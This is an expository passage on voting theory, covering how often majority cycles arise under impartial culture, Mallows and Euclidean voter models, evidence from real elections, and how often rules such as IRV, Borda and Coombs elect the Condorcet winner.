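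In *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, Zeitlin and Coupette (2025) asked how much the choice of distance measure limits the model. They studied p-norms, which raise each difference to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root, so that p = 1 gives ℓ1 and p = 2 gives ordinary distance. They proved that for every p-norm, any profile of n voters and m candidates fits in a space with min(n, m − 1) dimensions. Earlier work had shown this only for particular norms. They also proved that any two rankings fit in a plane under any norm, not only p-norms.

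These theorems show that suitable positions exist, but a simulation draws positions at random and may almost never produce them. For a large electorate with ten candidates, the theorem also requires nine dimensions, while political applications typically use one to three. Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work that finds that low-dimensional Euclidean models fit poorly, even in politics.

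### Voters who misjudge the candidates

The basic model assumes that voters know exactly where every candidate stands. A program can relax this assumption by adding a random error to each candidate's position before it calculates the distances. The effect depends on whether the error is the same for all voters.

If every voter in the example believes that B is at 0.65 instead of 0.5, the apparent order of the candidates becomes A, C, B. The profile is still single-peaked, and the median voter theorem still applies, but to the positions that voters perceive. If only some voters make this mistake, the profile may no longer be single-peaked. A voter at 0.3 who sees B at 0.65 has the ranking ACB, which is impossible when voters see B at its true position. Separate errors for each voter can therefore produce all six rankings and majority cycles, even on a line.

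As these separate errors grow, the true positions matter less and the profile approaches impartial culture, as it does in a Mallows model when φ approaches 1. With no errors, voters still disagree because their positions differ, whereas a Mallows model with φ = 0 makes them unanimous.

Candidates may also differ in qualities that all voters value, such as honesty or experience. A program can represent this by giving each candidate a bonus and subtracting it from every voter's distance to that candidate. A large bonus makes voters agree more about the candidate, whatever their own positions. According to *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?*, such differences in quality tend to suppress majority cycles, while policy differences on several issues tend to produce them.

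## How often majority voting produces a cycle

In a large election with three candidates, the probability of a majority cycle is about 8.8% under impartial culture (IC) and 6.25% under impartial anonymous culture (IAC). In a Mallows model with φ below 1, the probability falls to zero as the electorate grows. In a one-dimensional Euclidean model with an odd number of voters, it is zero. The probabilities differ because each model determines the margins between candidates differently.

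### The three-candidate limit under impartial culture

Suppose the number of voters is odd, so that no head-to-head vote can end in a tie. An election with three candidates then has either a Condorcet winner or a cycle. Under impartial culture each candidate is equally likely to be the Condorcet winner, so the probability of a cycle is one minus three times the probability that A beats both B and C.

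A's contests against B and C are not independent, because a voter who puts A first prefers A to both. If they were independent, A would win both with probability 1/4, some candidate would be the Condorcet winner with probability 3/4, and 25% of elections would have a cycle. To measure the dependence, suppose each voter contributes +1 to a contest if they prefer A and −1 otherwise. In the rankings ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA, A is first or last, so the voter's two numbers are equal and their product is +1. In BAC and CAB, A is in the middle and the product is −1. The average product is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. Each number has mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is also 1/3.

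A's two margins are sums of these numbers over all voters. By the central limit theorem, in a large electorate they approximately follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation. For two such variables with mean 0 and correlation r,

probability that both are positive = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

The formula comes from an angle. If two independent normal variables with mean 0 and equal variance give the coordinates of a point, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two correlated margins are combinations of such variables, and both are positive when the point lies in a wedge of 90° plus the angle whose sine is r. For r = 1/3 the wedge is 109.5° wide, which is 30.4% of the full circle. Each of the three candidates is therefore the Condorcet winner with probability 30.4%, and

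probability of a cycle = 1 − 3 × (1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π)) = 1/4 − (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.77%

Of the eight possible combinations of results in the three contests, six form a majority ranking and two form a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches 15.2% for each majority ranking and 4.4% for each cycle, according to *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020). Because each voter's ranking contains no cycle, a majority cycle is less likely than it would be if the contests were independent.

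Cycles are slightly less common in small electorates. Embar and Zeilberger's exact counts in *Counting Condorcet* give the probability of a cycle as 5.6% with three voters, 6.9% with five, 8.4% with 25 and 8.73% with 199. Merrill's simulations with 25 voters also gave 8.4%.

Even numbers of voters need separate treatment. Caizergues and colleagues proved that when the number of voters, n, is odd, the probability that a given candidate is the Condorcet winner differs from its limit by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. When n is even, the probability is below the limit by an amount that shrinks only as fast as 1/√n, because a tie in one contest can leave the election without a Condorcet winner. With three candidates, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is about 91% with 101 voters but only about 80% with 100. If a program counts every election without a Condorcet winner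 as a cycle, removing one of the 101 voters more than doubles the apparent frequency of cycles.

For very large electorates, a simulation can draw the margins directly from their joint normal distribution instead of drawing individual ballots, as Harrison-Trainor describes. The margins of two contests that share a candidate have correlation 1/3 when both are measured in that candidate's favour, and the margins of contests with no candidate in common have correlation 0. An election with ten candidates requires 45 random numbers, whether there are ten thousand voters or ten million.

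### Why impartial anonymous culture gives one in sixteen

Under IAC, every table of vote counts is equally likely, so the probability of a cycle is the share of tables that contain one. For an odd number of voters n and three candidates, Gehrlein and Lepelley give

probability of a cycle = (n − 1)(n + 7) / (16(n + 2)(n + 4))

This is 3.6% with three voters and approaches 1/16, or 6.25%, as n grows.

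Embar and Zeilberger found a short proof of the limit. Suppose that in a table A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two of these three majorities, while ACB, BAC and CBA agree with only one. The three margins and the counts of the last three rankings determine the whole table. Each margin is an odd positive number, so it can be written as 2x + 1. The three values of x and the three counts are six non-negative whole numbers that add up to (n − 3)/2. Every table with this cycle therefore corresponds to exactly one table for an electorate of about half the size. The number of tables grows with the fifth power of the number of voters, so halving the electorate leaves 1/32 of them. The cycle can also run in the other direction, which doubles the share to 1/16.

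Cycles under IAC do not depend on near-ties. Gehrlein and Lepelley point out that the model is equivalent to choosing the probabilities of the six rankings at random, with all combinations equally likely, and then drawing the votes independently. In a large electorate, the vote shares closely follow these probabilities, so a cycle occurs when the probabilities themselves contain one, as 1/16 of all combinations do. Adding voters does not remove such a cycle. Under impartial culture, all six rankings are equally likely, so cycles arise only from chance in the draw of votes.

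### Why Mallows and Euclidean electorates rarely have cycles

In a large Mallows electorate with φ below 1, the expected margins far exceed the random variation, so the majority almost always follows the central ranking and cycles almost never occur.

Caizergues and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens with three candidates. For large n, the probability that the top candidate of the central ranking fails to be the Condorcet winner is approximately

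√(2/(πn)) × φᵏ/(1 − φ) × (2/(1 + φ))ⁿ, where k is n/2 rounded up

Each additional pair of voters multiplies this probability by roughly 4φ/(1 + φ)², which is 0.89 at φ = 0.5 and 0.997 at φ = 0.9. The probability is about 0.03% with 101 voters at φ = 0.5, and about one in 14 million with 10,001 voters at φ = 0.9. Cycles are even rarer, because these figures include elections in which another candidate beats everyone.

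Simulation cannot measure such small probabilities. At φ = 0.5, Caizergues and colleagues also estimated how often the bottom candidate of the central ranking is the Condorcet winner, using 10,000 simulated profiles for each number of voters. With 30 or more voters, that candidate won in none of the simulated profiles, although the true probability is positive. For 100 voters, the simulation took 46 seconds, the exact calculation 17 seconds and the approximation less than a thousandth of a second.

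Perturbed Culture, which mixes one fixed ranking with random ones, produces few cycles for the same reason as the Mallows model. Embar and Zeilberger calculated an example in which one ranking has probability 3/8 and the other five have 1/8 each, which corresponds to θ = 0.25. The probability of a cycle is 1.7% with 59 voters and 0.9% with 79, compared with almost 9% under impartial culture.

Only 1 or 2% of the elections in Merrill's Euclidean simulations had no Condorcet winner. On a line, the median voter theorem rules out cycles. With two or more dimensions, cycles are possible, but candidates near the centre have an advantage. Suppose the voters' positions are symmetric around a central point, as in a normal distribution. If A is closer to the centre than B, the boundary between their supporters lies on B's side of the centre, so A's expected share of the vote is more than half. In a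 large electorate, the majority therefore ranks the candidates by their distance from the centre, and a cycle requires several candidates at almost the same distance.

Asymmetric electorates can have cycles that do not depend on chance. If three equal groups of voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which is possible when voters and candidates are points in a plane, every majority is two to one and the cycle remains however many voters there are. In spatial theory, cycles are even harder to avoid when every point in the space is an available policy. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, note that in several dimensions a policy that beats all others exists only under a demanding symmetry condition, which Plott described in 1967. McKelvey showed in 1979 that without this condition, majority preferences can cycle through the whole space. Merrill's low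 figures are consistent with these results because his elections had only a few candidates.

### More candidates

Under impartial culture, the probability that no candidate beats all the others rises quickly with the number of candidates. The limits for large electorates, from values that Harrison-Trainor collects, are:

| Candidates | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.6% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
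| 6 | 31.5% |
| 7 | 36.9% |
| 8 | 41.5% |
| 9 | 45.5% |
| 10 | 48.9% |

In Merrill's simulations with 25 voters and ten candidates, 47.5% of elections had no Condorcet winner. The share of elections with a cycle is higher, because cycles can also occur among the other candidates when there is a Condorcet winner.

A Condorcet winner among ten candidates has to win nine contests, each close to a coin toss under impartial culture. The correlation of 1/3 between these contests makes winning all nine more likely than if they were independent, because a candidate who happens to rank high on many ballots has an advantage against everyone. Even so, each added candidate is another opponent who could defeat them.

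With an odd number of voters, going from three to four candidates exactly doubles the probability that there is no Condorcet winner. Let q be the probability that candidate A beats two particular rivals. By inclusion-exclusion, the probability that A beats all three rivals in a four-candidate election is 1 − 3/2 + 3q minus the probability that A loses to all three. These two probabilities are equal by symmetry, because reversing every ballot turns three victories into three defeats, so each is (3q − 1/2)/2. Some candidate is therefore the Condorcet winner with probability 3q when there are three candidates and 4 × (3q − 1/2)/2 = 6q − 1 when there are four. The probabilities of having no Condorcet winner are 1 − 3q and 2 − 6q.

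In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Sauermann (2022) settled a question that had been open for about fifty years. She calculated how likely it is that a small group choosing from very many options, such as friends picking a holiday rental from a long list, can choose one without a majority preferring some other option. With 2k − 1 voters and m options under impartial culture, this probability is approximately a constant times m^(−(k − 1)/k). For three voters the constant is about 2.78 and the probability falls as 1/√m, a result that Robert May had already proved in 1971. With three voters and 10,000 options, the probability is about 2.8%. For larger groups it falls faster as options are added, almost in proportion to 1/m.

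Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, let both numbers grow. He proved that the probability of a Condorcet winner also tends to zero if the number of voters n is much larger than m⁴, and that it is then at most of the order of

√(log m) × log(log m)/m + m²/√n

With ten candidates m⁴ is 10,000, and with 100 it is 100 million. Pittel leaves open whether the result also holds for smaller electorates.

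These results are specific to impartial culture and don't apply to long lists of options in general. In a Mallows model with φ fixed below 1, new candidates join the bottom of the central ranking, so they are unlikely to beat the favourite. Sauermann considers it unsurprising that real friends usually find a rental, because some rentals are better than others.

### The condition under which impartial culture is the worst case

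Impartial culture makes cycles more likely than many other cultures do, but there are exceptions. Tsetlin and colleagues found a transitivity condition that excludes them for three candidates. If a random voter is at least as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, and at least as likely to prefer B to C as C to B, then the voter must also be at least as likely to prefer A to C as C to A. Among all cultures that meet this condition, impartial culture has the highest probability of a cycle as the number of voters goes to infinity. The theorem requires voters to draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, but allows them to rank candidates as equal.

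Suppose that A has an expected majority over B. By transitivity, at least one other pair also has an expected majority, and its direction means that any cycle would require the expected loser of at least one contest to win. The probability of this goes to zero as the electorate grows. The probability of a cycle can therefore have a positive limit only if all three pairs are tied in expectation.

The remaining step compares these tied cultures. For rankings without ties, the general formula is

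probability of a cycle = 1/4 − (arcsin r_A + arcsin r_B + arcsin r_C)/(2π)

where r_A is the correlation between A's two contests, and likewise for B and C. Each correlation equals 1 minus twice the probability that a voter ranks the candidate second. Exactly one candidate is second on each ballot, so the three correlations always add up to 1. Under this restriction the sum of the arcsines is smallest when all three correlations are 1/3, which means that each candidate is second on a third of the ballots. Impartial culture satisfies this.

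The formula also shows that some departures from impartial culture have little effect on the probability of a cycle. Suppose that all pairs remain tied, but one candidate is second on 60% of ballots and the others on 20% each. The correlations are then −0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, and the probability falls only from 8.8% to 7.7%. It reaches zero if a candidate is never second.

Allowing ties on ballots also makes cycles less likely. A 1995 simulation study by Jones and colleagues, discussed by Tsetlin and colleagues, made every ranking of three candidates equally likely, including rankings with ties. With about a million voters, cycles occurred in 5.6% of elections. Jones and colleagues considered this model more realistic and more consistent with the rarity of cycles in practice. The 2003 theorem weakens that argument, because any departure from impartial culture that satisfies the theorem's condition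 would have reduced the probability of a cycle, realistic or not.

The theorem does not apply to electorates of a fixed size. In one counterexample, the ranking ABC has probability 1/2 + 2ε, while BCA and CAB have probability 1/4 − ε each. For ε = 0.001, A is expected to beat B, and B to beat C, by wide margins, but A's expected lead over C is only 0.4% of the electorate. With 1,001 voters, C beats A about 45% of the time, and almost all of those elections have a cycle. With a million voters, the probability of a cycle is about 0.003%.

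Tsetlin and colleagues conjectured that the result holds for any number of candidates, but considered a rigorous proof intractable. Their main argument is that every majority cycle contains a cycle of three candidates, so the culture that produces cycles most often should probably treat every group of three as impartial culture does.

### Small departures can also make a cycle certain

List (2001) showed in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* how unstable the 8.8% figure is. A ranking and its exact reverse cancel out in every head-to-head contest, so removing such a pair of ballots doesn't change any margin. With three candidates and an odd number of voters, a cycle exists only if the ballots left once all such pairs are removed contain all three of ABC, BCA and CAB, or all three of their reverses, and each ranking makes up less than half of those ballots.

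The same calculation with probabilities instead of ballots gives the result for large electorates. If the remainder clearly fails the test, the probability of a cycle tends to zero. This happens, however small ε is, if one ranking's probability rises from 1/6 to 1/6 + ε and that of a suitable other ranking falls to 1/6 − ε. If the remainder clearly passes the test, the probability of a cycle tends to one. For example, suppose ABC, BCA and CAB each have probability 1/6 + 0.01 and the other three rankings each have probability 1/6 − 0.01. Then, on average, 51% of voters prefer A to B, 51% B to C and 51% C to A. With a million voters, these majorities are far larger than the random variation, so a cycle is practically certain.

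List calls it an empirical question which kind of departure is more common, but considers the first kind more plausible because its condition is less demanding and real cycles are rare. If a very small departure from impartial culture is equally likely to go in any direction, it leads to a cycle with probability 8.8%. The ballots in an impartial-culture election are an example of such a departure, because chance makes the shares of the six rankings slightly unequal.

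Sauermann identified the culture least likely to produce a Condorcet winner for any number of candidates and any odd number of voters. It arranges the m candidates in a circle and gives equal probability to the m rankings that read around it from different starting points. For three candidates, these are ABC, BCA and CAB. Three voters then produce a cycle with probability 22%, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture. For 23 voters, Embar and Zeilberger's counts give 86%. Sauermann's result refutes Gehrlein's earlier claim that impartial culture minimises the probability of a Condorcet winner. It is consistent with the 2003 theorem because this culture's own majority preferences form a cycle.

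### Cycles in real elections

The broadest recent evidence comes from Barbaro and Kurella, who studied 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries. They used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a set of national post-election surveys that ask respondents how much they like each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. They turned each respondent's ratings into a ranking with ties, placing unrated parties or candidates last. About 424,000 respondents gave at least one rating.

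None of the parliamentary elections had a cycle, and only one presidential election did, in Peru in 2011. If each election had only three options, impartial culture would predict about 22 cycles in 253 elections, and the 1995 model with ties would predict about 14. Many of the surveys covered more than three parties, which would raise the predictions.

Because a survey reaches only a sample of voters, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents and checked each for a cycle. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, no sample contained a cycle. In the Peruvian presidential election, 73.9% of the samples had no cycle. Weighting the respondents to correct for under-represented groups removed the cycle and made Alejandro Toledo the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of the samples. In the Croatian election of 2007, however, weighting produced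 cycles in 11.4% of samples. Cycles below a Condorcet winner were also rare, with four cases in the whole collection.

These ratings come from surveys, not ballots, so they depend on respondents' sincerity and on which parties the questionnaire included. However, ranked ballots from the United States give a similar result. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports that a database of 189 ranked elections from 2004 to 2022 contains one cycle, which occurred in a 2021 Minneapolis city council election.

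Citing earlier research, Barbaro and Kurella name two national elections that probably had a cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the US presidential election of 2016. Harrison-Trainor cites reports of cycles in votes in the US House of Representatives and in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. Another study cited by Barbaro and Kurella looked at 196 parliamentary elections. It found that in most of them no party strictly beat all the others, but in every one at least one party lost to none. So an election can lack a Condorcet winner without having a cycle.

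According to Electowiki, Andrew Myers, who runs a website for online polls, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. Part of the difference probably comes from ties, which are common in small polls and which these figures do not separate from cycles. But under impartial culture, the share of electorates with a Condorcet winner falls slightly as odd-sized electorates grow, and for even-sized ones it could not rise above 91%. If most options really differ in popularity, the share in large polls should be close to 100%.

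Tsetlin and colleagues give an example of an electorate large enough to make cycles unlikely. If there are 951 voters and the expected margin between every pair of candidates is at least 10% of the electorate, the expected loser of each pairwise contest wins with a probability of at most about 0.1%, so the probability of a cycle among three candidates is at most about 0.3%.

### Testing the defence of simple assumptions

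Gehrlein and Lepelley defend impartial culture and IAC with six arguments. The models are useful when real ballots are scarce. They tend to exaggerate paradoxes that involve majority preferences, so a low frequency under them shows that a paradox is rare in practice. Researchers can use them to compare voting rules. The models lead to exact formulas in which researchers can change one quantity at a time, and others can check these formulas mathematically. Results from several simple models can also show whether a comparison between rules depends on the assumptions.

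The case for exact formulas is strong. For instance, the formula for tied cultures isolates the effect of how often each candidate comes second, which would be difficult with real ballots. The argument about scarce data has weakened since 2010, at least for cycles, because researchers now have large collections of surveys and ranked ballots. Regenwetter and his co-authors had already used distributions based on surveys instead of purely theoretical ones, as Van Deemen recommended in 1999.

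The argument that impartial culture exaggerates how often cycles occur is the most important, because only it leads from an unrealistic model to a conclusion about real elections. Gehrlein and Lepelley treat the impartial-culture probability as an upper bound for any culture that is not biased towards producing either a cycle or a Condorcet winner. With three candidates and a large electorate, the 2003 theorem supports this bound, and the real elections are consistent with a bound of 9%.

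The argument is much weaker with more candidates. Even if the conjecture of Tsetlin and colleagues is correct, a bound of 49% for ten candidates does not show that cycles are rare. The surveys and ballots do show this, but that evidence does not depend on impartial culture. The bound also applies only if the electorate's own majority preferences contain no cycle. A researcher studying how often real electorates have cycles can't assume this, and data that establish it would already answer the question.

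Impartial culture may not give the highest frequency for other paradoxes. Gehrlein and Lepelley's tables include a rule for three candidates that gives 1 point for a first place, 0.75 for a second and none for a third. When a Condorcet winner exists, this rule elects the Condorcet loser in 0.81% of large elections under impartial culture and 0.96% under IAC. Both figures are small, and Gehrlein and Lepelley describe such cases as minor aberrations, but the frequency is higher under IAC, whereas cycles are more frequent under impartial culture.

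## How often each voting rule elects the Condorcet winner

With four candidates and 1,000 voters, instant-runoff voting (IRV) has a Condorcet efficiency of 92% under impartial culture, slightly above the Borda rule's 89%. Under a Euclidean model in which the candidates stand close together, IRV's efficiency falls to 32%, far below Borda's 85%.

### Four candidates and four issues

These figures come from the 1978 study by Chamberlin and Cohen, who compared impartial culture with a Euclidean model of four issues. Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, describes how they drew the positions. A voter's position on the first issue comes from a normal distribution, and the position on each later issue is the position on the previous one plus new random noise. Chamberlin and Cohen then rescaled the issues to equal variance. They drew candidates' positions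 the same way, with a low, medium or high spread.

Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reprints the Condorcet efficiencies for 1,000 voters:

| Rule | IC | Low dispersion | Medium dispersion | High dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 69% | 27% | 33% | 70% |
| IRV | 92% | 32% | 60% | 84% |
| Borda | 89% | 85% | 86% | 97% |
| Coombs | 91% | 81% | 99% | 99% |

Hayes prints the same figures for plurality and Borda, but leaves out the other two rules.

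With 21 voters, IRV again scores 92% under impartial culture, but it scores 72% instead of 32% at low dispersion. A likely reason is that the median of 21 voters typically differs from the true centre by about a quarter of the voters' standard deviation on each issue. If the candidates form a tight cluster, the whole cluster can then lie on one side of the median. In that case, the Condorcet winner is often the outermost candidate on the side facing the median, who also gets many first-place votes. With 1,000 voters, the typical difference is only 4% of a standard deviation, so the Condorcet winner is usually the most central candidate.

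### Five candidates in nine settings

Merrill tested the same four rules, as well as runoff, approval voting and Black's rule. In a runoff, the two candidates with the most first-place votes go on to a second round. Simulations of approval voting usually assume that voters approve every candidate whose utility to them is above average. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, so its Condorcet efficiency is 100% by definition.

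The table shows four of Merrill's eight Euclidean settings and the random society, which produces the same rankings as impartial culture. "Correlated" means a correlation of 0.5 between issues.

| Rule | Random society | Dispersion 1, two correlated issues | Dispersion 1, four uncorrelated issues | Dispersion 0.5, two correlated issues | Dispersion 0.5, four uncorrelated issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
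| Plurality | 60% | 57% | 81% | 21% | 42% |
| Runoff | 82% | 80% | 96% | 31% | 62% |
| IRV | 88% | 78% | 97% | 34% | 72% |
| Approval | 67% | 74% | 84% | 73% | 82% |
| Borda | 85% | 86% | 92% | 84% | 88% |
| Coombs | 90% | 97% | 97% | 90% | 94% |

Halving the relative dispersion from 1 to 0.5 lowers the rate at which IRV elects the Condorcet winner by 25 to 45 percentage points, depending on the other settings, but lowers Borda's rate by only 2 to 4. With four uncorrelated issues and a dispersion of 1, IRV's rate is higher than in the random society. IRV's low rates in the Euclidean model therefore come from candidates being less spread out than the voters.

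These figures also come from Accurate Democracy, but other sources support them. Hayes prints the same values for plurality, Borda and approval voting in the uncorrelated settings. elsim's *Examples* re-runs Merrill's simulations, and its results for these rules are all within five points of his. In the hardest setting, with two correlated issues and a dispersion of 0.5, the re-run gives 21.7% for plurality, 35.9% for IRV and 93.5% for Coombs. Merrill's Euclidean elections had 201 voters according to Hayes, but 1,000 according to Accurate Democracy.

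The dispersion scales of the two studies do not seem to be comparable, so the trend within each study is more reliable than any comparison between them. Hayes reports that Chamberlin and Cohen's medium setting gives candidates the same variance as voters, which should correspond to Merrill's dispersion of 1. At that setting, plurality scores 33% with four candidates, but Merrill reports 67% with five candidates and four correlated issues. The extra candidate should have lowered Merrill's figure. Hayes considers Chamberlin and Cohen's correlations arbitrary and doubts that their results generalise, but those correlations average 0.55, close to Merrill's 0.5, so they can hardly explain such a large gap. Chamberlin and Cohen's low setting is also uncertain, since Hayes gives it as 0.04 and Accurate Democracy as 0.4.

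### How rivals squeeze a central candidate

The earlier example with voters spread uniformly from 0 to 1, A at 0.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.6 shows why IRV fails. B is the Condorcet winner, but the rules disagree:

- Plurality elects C, who has 45% of first places. A has 35% and B only 20%.
- IRV removes B first. A quarter of B's voters go to A and the rest to C, who wins by 60% to 40%.
- Coombs removes A, whom 60% of voters rank last. B then beats C by 55% to 45%.
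- Borda elects B, who gets 120 points per 100 voters. C gets 105 and A gets 75.

B gets few first places because it has a rival on each side. The voters closest to a middle candidate are those between the midpoints to its two neighbours. That stretch is half the distance between the neighbours, so in the example it covers 0.2 of the line wherever B stands between A and C. The outer candidates also get the first-place votes of everyone beyond them.

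Moving the candidates closer together makes this worse. Put the middle candidate at 0.5 and the other two at equal distances on either side:

| Distance to each neighbour | Middle candidate's first places | Each outer candidate's first places | Middle candidate's vote against either rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 45% | 55% |

The middle candidate is the Condorcet winner in every row. But when the distance is below one third, this candidate has the fewest first-place votes, so both plurality and IRV elect someone else.

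Chamberlin and Cohen's simulations show the same pattern. At low dispersion with 1,000 voters, the Condorcet winner was the candidate nearest the centre of the electorate in 87% of elections. Borda elected the nearest candidate in 81% of elections, Coombs in 75%, IRV in 33% and plurality in 23%. Plurality elected the candidate furthest from the centre in 38%.

IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in the 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* places the three candidates from left to right as Mary Peltola, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first-place votes, so IRV eliminated him and Peltola beat Palin in the final round.

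Borda is less affected by the squeeze because it also counts second places, and a central candidate gets many of them. Coombs is less affected because it eliminates the candidate with the most last places, and on a line only the two outermost candidates can come last. This protection is weaker when there are more issues. With four candidates and four issues, each candidate is normally the furthest from voters in some direction, so even the most central one can receive last places. That may be why Coombs drops to 81% in Chamberlin and Cohen's low setting.

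Additional issues make it harder for rivals to surround a candidate. It takes at least two rivals on a line, three in a plane and five in four dimensions. In Merrill's elections with a dispersion of 0.5 and uncorrelated issues, IRV's efficiency rises from 38% with two issues to 72% with four. With correlated issues, which stretch the electorate towards a line, it rises only from 34% to 50%. However, a candidate's territory can be very small even when rivals don't surround it. IRV scored 32% in Chamberlin and Cohen's low setting, although the four candidates could not surround one another.

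It is unclear whether real candidates stand this close together. Accurate Democracy associates low dispersion with candidates who all court the large group of voters in the middle. But Merrill's results suggest that candidates who want to win would not all converge on the median under plurality, runoff or IRV. Under these rules, outer candidates have the advantage when all the candidates are close to the centre, and central candidates have it when the field is spread out, so some intermediate spread should make both positions equally attractive. Hayes adds that under Borda and approval voting, the advantage of central candidates depends little on dispersion.

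### Why impartial culture hides the squeeze

Under impartial culture, no candidate is central, and no two candidates are similar enough to split a group of supporters. A candidate becomes the Condorcet winner by happening to rank high on many ballots, which usually brings extra first places too. A ballot that ranks a candidate first also counts for that candidate against every rival. The correlation between a candidate's number of first places and their margin over a given rival is 0.71 with three candidates and 0.5 with five.

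The link between first places and head-to-head victories helps IRV. With three candidates, IRV misses the Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first places and is eliminated in the first round, because a Condorcet winner who reaches the final pair wins. This is rare when candidates who win head-to-head also tend to have many first places. In the elsim re-run, IRV elects the Condorcet winner in 96% of three-candidate elections in the random society, compared with 72% in a Euclidean model with two correlated issues and a dispersion of 0.5.

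Condorcet efficiency is calculated only from elections that have a Condorcet winner, which excludes many elections under impartial culture but few in the Euclidean model. The remaining elections under impartial culture are mostly close, and a rule that fails to elect the Condorcet winner often elects someone almost as popular.

### More candidates change the order even under impartial culture

IRV's lead over Borda under impartial culture depends on the number of candidates. The elsim re-run gives these Condorcet efficiencies, with two correlated issues in both Euclidean models:

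| Candidates | Random society: IRV | Borda | Dispersion 1: IRV | Borda | Dispersion 0.5: IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 91% | 94% | 91% | 72% | 89% |
| 4 | 93% | 87% | 87% | 89% | 50% | 86% |
| 5 | 89% | 86% | 79% | 87% | 36% | 84% |
| 7 | 84% | 85% | 65% | 85% | 20% | 81% |

Under impartial culture, Borda catches up with IRV at seven candidates and leads by 84% to 77% at ten. In the Euclidean model with a dispersion of 1, it leads from four candidates on. With more candidates, IRV has more rounds in which it can eliminate the Condorcet winner, while Borda's efficiency declines only slowly. A study of three-candidate elections could therefore find IRV better under both models, even though this result doesn't hold for larger fields.

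At a dispersion of 0.5, plurality elects the Condorcet winner less often than a random draw would once there are six candidates. With six candidates, the rates are 13.5% for plurality and 16.7% for a random draw. With seven, they are 8.5% and 14.3%.

### Social-utility efficiency

Condorcet efficiency treats all misses alike, whether the winner is almost as good for the electorate as the Condorcet winner or much worse. Merrill therefore also measured social-utility efficiency, which adds up each candidate's utility over all voters and compares averages over many elections:

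social-utility efficiency = (elected candidate's average − random candidate's average) / (best candidate's average − random candidate's average)

A score of 100% means the rule always elects the candidate with the highest total utility. A rule that does no better than a random draw scores 0%, and one that does worse has a negative score. Hayes attributes this formula to Robert Weber, who called the measure effectiveness.

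In the example with A, B and C, suppose a voter's utility falls by one for each unit of distance. The average distance to voters is 0.34 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.26 for C, so a random candidate's average is about 0.283. If this were the only election, electing C would score (0.283 − 0.26)/(0.283 − 0.25), or 70%, and electing A would score −170%. IRV elects C instead of B, the Condorcet winner, but this lowers the voters' average utility by only 0.01.

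Merrill's results for five candidates, again from Accurate Democracy, are:

| Rule | Random society | Dispersion 0.5, two correlated issues |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70% | −1% |
| Runoff | 81% | 28% |
| IRV | 82% | 40% |
| Approval | 90% | 96% |
| Borda | 95% | 97% |
| Coombs | 87% | 92% |
| Black | 93% | 96% |

Borda beats IRV on utility by 13 points in the random society and by 57 points when the candidates are close together. Approval voting and IRV also keep the same order on utility, but they switch places on Condorcet efficiency, where IRV leads by 21 points in the random society and trails by 39 in the hardest Euclidean setting. On utility, impartial culture ranks these rules in the same order as the Euclidean model but greatly understates the differences between them.

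Borda's high score in the random society follows from how the model generates utilities. If a voter's five utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, their expected values from best to worst are 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. These are equally spaced, like Borda points, so the Borda winner always has the highest expected total utility given the ballots. The Borda winner may not be the Condorcet winner, so Hayes's claim that electing the Condorcet winner maximises expected utility whenever one exists is wrong for uniform utilities. Merrill's figures are consistent with this, since Borda scores 95% and Black's rule 93%, and the two rules differ only when there is a Condorcet winner whom Borda does not elect.

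No rule could reach 100% on both measures, because the Condorcet winner is often not the candidate with the highest total utility. Across Merrill's nine settings, a rule that always elected the candidate with the highest total utility would have a Condorcet efficiency of 78% to 90%.

The scores also depend on how the utilities are scaled. For two candidates in a random society, Weber's formula gives every rule 81.65%, while Merrill reports 100%. Hayes concludes that Merrill cannot have used exactly the same method. Rescaling each voter's utilities to run from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best removes the difference, because the majority winner of two candidates then always has the higher total utility. With three candidates and many voters, the same rescaling gives about 82% for plurality and 95% for Borda, close to Merrill's 83% and 95%. Without rescaling, Weber's formulas give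 75% and 87%.

Accurate Democracy objects to the measure because many people doubt that one voter's utility can be compared with another's, and because subtracting the random candidate's score makes the differences between rules look larger. But plurality also does poorly outside Merrill's model. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, took utilities from the ratings that respondents gave candidates in US presidential election surveys from 1972 to 1984. Approval voting and a Condorcet rule elected candidates with very similar average utility, and plurality did significantly worse. Green-Armytage and colleagues generated elections in six ways, and plurality was among the few poor performers in all of them, while most rules had very similar scores.

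### Polarised electorates and uncertain voters

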